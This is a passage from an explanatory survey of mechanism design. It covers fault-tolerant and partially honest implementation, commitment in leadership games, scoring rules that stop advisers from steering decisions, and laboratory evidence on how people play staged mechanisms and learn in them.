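Ortner removes this equilibrium by also requiring Eliaz's fault tolerance, with at most one faulty player. If one of the two honest players joins the lie, four players name the false state and none of them is decisive. All four would then rather tell the truth, so the equilibrium isn't fault tolerant. Unanimous honesty is fault tolerant because three of the five players still name the true state even if one faulty player and one other player lie. With four players, two lies would leave only two honest reports, which is not a majority. With at least five players who all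 dislike pointless lies, the mechanism implements every social choice function exactly.

This may not show much about real liars. Suppose each of the three liars gains 0.4 from the false state, dislikes a pointless lie by 0.001, and thinks there is a 1% chance that an honest player will join in by mistake. Telling the truth saves 0.001 in that 1% of cases but loses 0.4 in the other 99%, for an average saving of 0.00001 and an average loss of 0.396. A player who maximises expected utility would therefore keep lying. Fault tolerance excludes the lie because one possible mistake would make it pointless, however unlikely that mistake is.

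Ortner gets the same prediction from *stochastic stability*, which identifies where a group will spend most of its time if its members keep revising their strategies and rarely make mistakes. In the five-player example, if one of the three liars tells the truth by accident, the other two lose their influence and may become honest before the first goes back to lying. If everyone starts out honest, at least two accidents must happen before anyone has a reason to lie. Mistakes in this argument actually happen and move the group from one equilibrium to another, so it suits a committee that meets every week better than a single vote.

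Other papers assume less honesty but use more elaborate mechanisms. Ortner credits the idea of studying minimal honesty to Matsushima, who used a mechanism like the one he designed with Abreu to implement any social choice function exactly with three minimally honest players. Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen showed in 2012 that one partly honest player is enough to implement a rule in Nash equilibrium if the rule satisfies no veto power.

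### Small concessions and small shares

A player who moves first can often break another player's tie by giving up a little payoff. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a random one, and a follower then chooses a best reply. Suppose Ann leads and Ben follows in this game, where Ann's payoff is listed first.

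| | Ben: Left | Ben: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Ann: Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If they chose at the same time, Ann would pick Top, Ben would pick Left, and Ann would get 1. If she instead commits to picking Bottom with probability 1/2, Ben is indifferent between Left and Right, and Ann gets 2.5 if he picks Right but only 0.5 if he picks Left. If she raises the probability of Bottom to 0.51, Ben gets 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so he strictly prefers Right. Ann then gets 2.49, giving up 0.01 so that her payoff no longer depends on Ben choosing Right when he is indifferent.

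As in virtual implementation, Ann can get as close to 2.5 as she likes but never reach it if Ben might break ties against her. She has to give up more if Ben ignores small gains. If he needs an advantage of 0.1 before he will act on it, she has to pick Bottom with probability 0.55, which leaves her with 2.45. No concession works if Ben's two replies give him the same payoff whatever Ann does.

von Stengel and Zamir find that, taking all equilibria together, leadership gives the leader payoffs at least as high as those from Nash or correlated equilibria of the original game. Later work adds trembles to commitment. In games with several moves, *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018) asks that the leader's commitment remain optimal in situations that play should never reach, and that it withstand small mistakes by the follower.

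Suppose a firm can launch project X, which succeeds with probability 0.6, or project Y, which succeeds with probability 0.05, and success is worth 1. An adviser on a flat fee is also indifferent between recommending X and Y. Paying for accurate forecasts can make matters worse. Under the logarithmic score, the adviser receives the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. An honest forecast earns −0.67 on average for X but −0.20 for Y, because Y's outcome is easier to predict. If the firm launches whichever project looks better and scores only that forecast, the adviser can earn more by claiming that X will almost certainly fail. The firm then launches Y and never tests the claim. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes this incentive to steer the decision towards the less variable action.

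One solution is another planner's lottery. As *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) recounts, Yiling Chen and Ian Kash showed that an adviser has a strict incentive to forecast honestly about every action only if the decision-maker chooses each action with positive probability. The firm could launch the better-looking project with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01, then divide the adviser's score by the probability of the project it launched. On average the adviser receives the sum of the two projects' scores, whichever project looks better, and so gains nothing by steering the firm's choice. The firm loses 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.0055 on average by sometimes launching the wrong project.

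Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a different solution in 2020, partly for AI systems that both predict and act. The firm gives the adviser a share of the proceeds. If the share is 0.1%, recommending X is worth 0.0006 to the adviser and recommending Y is worth 0.00005, so the firm gets the right recommendation and never has to launch the worse project. The firm can also sell the adviser shares at a price that rises as the adviser buys more but doesn't depend on the project. The adviser buys until the price exceeds what a share is worth, which reveals the project's expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that schemes of this kind can't give a strict incentive to reveal anything else about the possible results.

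Competition between advisers can replace both the lottery and the share. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes paying two or more advisers by a zero-sum score, so they can't all gain by making the result easier to predict. The firm acts on the most favourable forecast that anyone gives for each project. If one adviser understates X's prospects, another can forecast them honestly, which leads the firm to launch X, and then earn a better score for accuracy. In every equilibrium, the firm chooses the best action.

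A single adviser with a small share is easier to arrange but, like Alice in the fuel example, easy to bribe. Alice's share makes X worth only 0.00055 more to her than Y, so a supplier could get her to recommend Y by paying her 0.001.

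## How people and learning rules behave in these games

Glazer and Rosenthal doubted that people would follow a long deletion argument, but Abreu and Matsushima thought their mechanism would do reasonably well. Sefton and Yavaş tested the mechanism with students at Pennsylvania State University in 1993. They used Glazer and Rosenthal's game, in which the planner wants both players to choose blue, which gives them 240 points each, instead of red, which gives them 480 each. Without a mechanism, 22 of 24 students chose red.

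In the main experiment, 90 students played in three sessions of 30. The game had 4 pieces in one session, 8 in another and 12 in the third, and the fine for choosing red first was always 90 points. Each student played 14 paid rounds, always against a new opponent, and earned $0.25 per 100 points.

A matching pair of reds is worth 60 points with 8 pieces and 40 with 12. Both are less than the fine, so theory predicts blue throughout in those sessions. With 4 pieces, a pair is worth 120 points, and many other equilibria remain.

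The results were almost the opposite. In the session with 4 pieces, 29 of 30 forms were entirely blue in the last round. In the sessions with 8 and 12 pieces, only about one form in thirty was entirely blue over the last seven rounds. Students in all three sessions typically chose blue three or four times and then red for the rest. Sefton and Yavaş conclude that students carried out up to about four rounds of deletion. Four blue choices fill a form with 4 pieces but only a third of a form with 12, so adding pieces reduced the share of blue.

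Switching to red early made sense given how others played. With 12 pieces, suppose the opponent chooses four blues and then eight reds. Copying the opponent earns 310 points, switching to red one step later earns 360, and choosing blue throughout earns 80. A best-response agent that correctly predicted its opponent would therefore choose five blues before switching to red.

The 50 points gained by waiting one step were worth 12.5 cents, so low stakes may explain why some students ignored them. But choosing blue throughout would have cost students money, so low stakes don't explain why they avoided it. Higher stakes alone would not have made the predicted strategy a good reply to such opponents.

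Sefton and Yavaş ran a second experiment with 90 students, in which blue was better for both players but riskier. With 4 pieces, 43% of forms were all blue. With 8 pieces, 11 of 30 forms were all blue in the first round and none were in the last, but with 12 pieces the share was 38%. More pieces helped in one comparison, though each number was tested in only one session. The students also received no explanation of the deletion argument, although Abreu and Matsushima had suggested giving players one.

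### Does it help to move in turn?

Glazer and Perry had hoped that working backwards through a sequential game would be easier than deleting strategies. Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, compared the two methods with 174 students in ten sessions. Two players each got 100 points if they agreed on the option the planner wanted and 200 if they agreed on the other. The game had ten pieces and a fine of 50 points, and each point was worth one cent.

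In the simultaneous version, the fine fell on whoever chose the unwanted option first. In the sequential version, players saw all earlier choices, and the fine fell on whoever chose that option last. Each student played three practice rounds and then 14 paid rounds.

| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome, first paid round | 0 of 43 games | 3 of 44 games |
| Predicted outcome, last round | 30% | 18% |
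| Predicted outcome, all paid rounds | 15% | 10% |
| Lowest and highest session | 0% and 37% | 0% and 31% |
| Undominated strategies | 95% | 98% (second movers) |

Nearly all the students avoided strictly dominated strategies, as a best-response agent would. But the further assumption that players trust one another to reason through every later step did not hold. Having players move in turn didn't fix this, and most differences between the two versions were not statistically significant.

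Play moved towards the prediction. Students began with three or four choices of the option the planner wanted, and by the last round they chose it most of the time. Katok and colleagues suggest that people learn to eliminate more strategies as they meet new opponents. This is encouraging for a mechanism that the same people use often, but less so for one they use once. Results also varied widely between sessions with identical rules, which is a reason for caution about the earlier experiment, because it had only one session for each number of pieces.

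### Retaliation in mechanisms with stages

In Moore and Repullo's method, a seller can challenge a buyer's announcement and have the buyer fined. The method requires only a few steps of reasoning, but Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* that the fines provoke retaliation even when the seller's challenge is justified.

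According to the paper's online appendix, the buyer in the main experiment could announce any value v from 100 to 300 and then paid 70 + 0.75(v − 100). After a challenge, the buyer paid a fine of 250 and could buy the good for v + 5. If the buyer refused this offer, the seller was also fined 250.

Suppose the good is worth 260 and the buyer announces 240, which lowers the price from 190 to 175. If the seller challenges, the players' total payoffs are as follows.

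| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 85 | 175 |
| Challenge, and the buyer accepts the offer | −235 | 495 |
| Challenge, and the buyer refuses | −250 | −250 |

Refusing costs the buyer 15 and the seller 745, so a buyer refuses if he would give up slightly more than 2 cents to make the seller lose a dollar. The seller should challenge only if the chance that the buyer accepts is above 57%. In the experiment, buyers usually retaliated when challenged. Sellers challenged small lies only about 20% of the time, and buyers regularly told such lies.

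This result tests the assumption that players care only about their own payoffs. Small trembles would not fix the mechanism, because players usually refused the offer deliberately.

Fehr and colleagues redesigned the mechanism to use the seller's anger too. Both players now announce the value, and if the announcements differ, the seller pays a fine before deciding whether to challenge. An honest seller who has just been fined because the buyer lied has more reason to retaliate. Challenging is also less risky, because the seller pays no second fine if the challenge fails. With the same prices and fines, the chance of acceptance needed to justify a challenge falls from 57% to 35%.

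The new mechanism produced high rates of honesty in the laboratory. In theory, however, some combinations of vindictive players can create a bad equilibrium that the old mechanism lacks, in which both players announce the same false value.

### Fear that honesty will be punished

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, chose payoffs that made retaliation expensive. The good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, who was supposed to pay half its value. A challenged buyer paid a fine of 25 and could then buy the good for 25 if they had announced "low" or for 75 if they had announced "high".

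When both players knew the value, the later stages worked well. Sellers challenged more than 90% of lies and fewer than 5% of honest announcements, and buyers accepted more than 90% of the offers that followed a lie. But buyers with a valuable good lied over 30% of the time.

Buyers seem to lie because they fear a mistaken challenge. An honest buyer gets 35 if the seller accepts the announcement but loses 25 after a challenge, because paying 75 for the good would be even worse. A buyer who lies and expects a challenge can count on 20. Lying is therefore better for a buyer who thinks the chance of a mistaken challenge is above 25%. The actual rate was below 5%.

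In a separate treatment, Aghion and colleagues asked buyers about their beliefs. Most of the buyers who lied thought lying paid better, but so did most of the honest ones. Much of the honesty therefore seems to have come from a preference for telling the truth, as in theories of partial honesty. When the researchers barred sellers from challenging an announcement of "high", lying fell sharply.

Here, honesty would be worth 15 more than lying if nobody made mistakes, but the buyers feared mistakes frequent enough to outweigh that advantage. Selten's trembles can only break ties, because their probabilities shrink to zero.

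The experiment also tested what happens when players are slightly unsure of the value. When each player's signal was right only 90% or 95% of the time, the share of buyers who announced "low" after a high signal rose by 15 to 25 percentage points, and experience didn't reduce it. Signals that were right 99% of the time had as large an effect as those that were right 95% of the time, which supports the earlier theoretical warning about small doubts. With noisy signals, barring challenges to "high" no longer solved the problem, and lies remained common.

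### How often people err, and how often others expect it

In most games it is hard to tell a mistake from spite or a clever guess about the opponent. Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026), in *Off-Path Beliefs*, avoided this problem by asking people to choose between amounts of money for themselves. Anyone who takes £0.95 when £1.05 is available has almost certainly made a mistake.

The experiment had 225 participants who made choices and another 225 who predicted them, recruited online in the United Kingdom. Those making choices first faced nine pairs of amounts that differed by £0.10, £0.60 or £1.20. In 27 further rounds, they picked one of two boxes and then one of the two amounts inside it. Choosing a box that ruled out the highest amount was an *off-path* move, one that a player who makes no mistakes would never make. The researchers paid each participant for one round drawn at random.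 Those making predictions could win £3, and more accurate predictions gave them a better chance of winning.

| | What people did | What others expected on average |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the lower amount in a single choice | 2.37% | 14.17% |
| Made an off-path move | 5.73% | 16.96% |
| Increase in later errors after an off-path move | 10.3 points | 4.3 points |

People expected about six times as many errors in single choices as actually occurred. Some of this gap may come from careless answers, which are more likely to raise than lower an average when the true rate is close to zero. The participants also predicted strangers' choices without having to act on the predictions.

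If players act on such beliefs, they will be much more cautious than perfect equilibrium predicts. Suppose again that playing safe gains Ann 1 if Ben errs. She should give up at most 0.024 for safety at the true error rate of 2.37%, but she would give up as much as 0.165 at the expected rate of 14.17%.

Such pessimism would help the three voters who prefer a but all expect b. A voter who thinks each of the others has a 14% chance of voting for a by mistake has a substantial reason to vote for a. But participants gave off-path moves a probability of exactly zero in 36% of their predictions. A best-response agent with that belief would still be indifferent between equally good strategies. Some of these participants may have meant "almost never". If so, the lexicographic version of perfect equilibrium could still apply to them.

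### Mistakes that come in clusters

In games where players move in turn, Gonçalves and colleagues found that a player's mistakes at different decisions were related, although Selten's theory treats them as independent. People chose the lower amount about 2.4% of the time in single choices, but about 12.7% of the time after an off-path move. If the errors had been independent, about 0.14% of sequential choices would have contained both an off-path move and a choice of the lower amount. At the observed rates, about 0.73% would, roughly five times as many.

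The likely reason is that some people are more error-prone than others. People who made more mistakes in the single choices also made more off-path moves and more mistakes afterwards. An off-path move is therefore evidence that the person who made it is error-prone, and the evidence is stronger when the move gives up more payoff.

The people making predictions only partly allowed for this. Gonçalves and colleagues estimate that these predictors used about one ninth of the information in an off-path move. Even so, their average forecast of another error after such a move was about 18.5%, which was above the true rate because they had initially expected too many errors. More than one in eight participants gave every off-path move a probability of zero. These participants didn't think errors were more likely after seeing one, much as Selten's theory assumes, although the people they were predicting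 did not behave that way.

This matters for mechanisms with stages, where a seller who catches a lie has to predict what the liar will choose next. It also casts doubt on the assumption that different players, such as Ben and Carol, make mistakes independently, although the experiment didn't test that directly.

The data give some support to Myerson's idea that costlier mistakes are rarer. But the error rate averaged 2.37% and never exceeded 4.44% for any pair of amounts, so the difference was modest, far smaller than the extreme differences that proper equilibrium assumes.

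People also seemed to guard against their own future errors, which Selten's sequential theory allows but van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium does not. They were more likely to choose the off-path box when its lower amount was better than the other box's. This would have made financial sense only if their chance of choosing badly later was above one in six, which is much higher than the error rates in single choices.

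The experiment also bears on Jackson's worry about tiny incentives. Each choice had only a 1 in 36 chance of determining the payment, close to the 3% chance in the fuel mechanism. A difference of £0.10 was therefore worth less than a third of a penny on average, yet at least 95% of people chose the higher amount. People can evidently act on very small expected gains when the comparison is obvious and they have no competing motive. Alice's choice between coal and nuclear could be presented just as simply, but a bribe or a grudge would still give her a competing motive.

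### Learning instead of reasoning

Players who can't reason through a mechanism may still learn to use it well. Cabrales and Serrano, in *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics*, study agents who move towards strategies that would have done better against recent play. Agents can drift towards honesty when several reports conflict, as in Matsushima's mechanism with players in a circle. Cabrales and Serrano cite a 2003 laboratory experiment in which a similar mechanism produced the desired outcome 80% of the time. Maskin's mechanism did substantially worse when the rule sometimes selected a player's worst alternative.

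*Correlated equilibrium implementation* considers another kind of learning. In a *correlated equilibrium*, the players' messages may depend on one another, as when a traffic light tells one driver to go and another to stop. Let σ(m) be the probability of the message combination m. For every message mᵢ that player i may send and every alternative mᵢ′,

Σ σ(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(mᵢ′, m₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

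where m₋ᵢ stands for the others' messages and the sum runs over all of them. So a player who knows which message they are supposed to send has no reason to send another. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, but many other patterns of play do too, so the planner has more bad equilibria to exclude.

The main theorem is that, with lotteries and money, and at least two players who know the state, a social choice function can be fully implemented in correlated equilibrium if and only if it satisfies Maskin monotonicity. Nash implementation also requires this condition, so the planner can implement just as many rules in correlated equilibrium as in Nash equilibrium.

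The result matters for learning because Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that players can reach correlated equilibria by *regret matching*. A player calculates how much more each message would have earned on average in past rounds, then chooses messages with probabilities proportional to these regrets. For example, if one message would have earned 2 more per round, another 1 more, and no other message would have done better, the player next chooses them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The player does not need to know anyone else's preferences.

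The paper simulates a buyer who values a good at 12 or 20 and a seller whose cost is 2 or 8. The planner wants a price of 6 if the value is 12 and the cost is 2, and a price of 10 otherwise. In the simulations, the buyer's value is 12 and the seller's cost is 8. If both claim that the cost is 2, the seller loses 2 by selling at 6, but can expose the lie and sell half a unit for 3, losing only 1. The buyer and seller start with random messages and use regret matching in three mechanisms.

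| Mechanism | Rounds needed to learn | Extra payments |
|---|---|---|
| The new mechanism | About 200 | None in equilibrium |
| The finite mechanism of Chen and colleagues | Typically 2,500 or more | Significantly more while learning |
| A variant with lotteries always in use | About 5,000 | Continue throughout |

The third mechanism, labeled "AM92" in the paper, is the mechanism of Chen and colleagues with a small, permanent chance that the lotteries rewarding honesty are used. It lacks the long sequence of reports in the mechanism that Abreu and Matsushima published in 1992. According to the paper, that sequence would probably make learning slower still.

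The simulations cover only two agents and one true state, so they don't show that the new mechanism is generally at least ten times as fast. Its fines are larger than anything a player could gain from changing the outcome, whereas Abreu and Matsushima wanted to use only small ones. The paper's example of regret matching compares each message with the player's whole record. In general, that version guarantees only a weaker condition than correlated equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't by itself explain the speed of the simulated learning.

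Even 200 rounds is more than ten times as many as the students played in the Abreu–Matsushima experiments, and a buyer and seller may use a contract only once. The simulated agents also have an advantage over people who learn from experience, because they can calculate a lottery's average payoff without waiting for it to be used. If a lottery has a 1% chance of being used, someone who learns only from actual results will wait 100 rounds on average to see it once.
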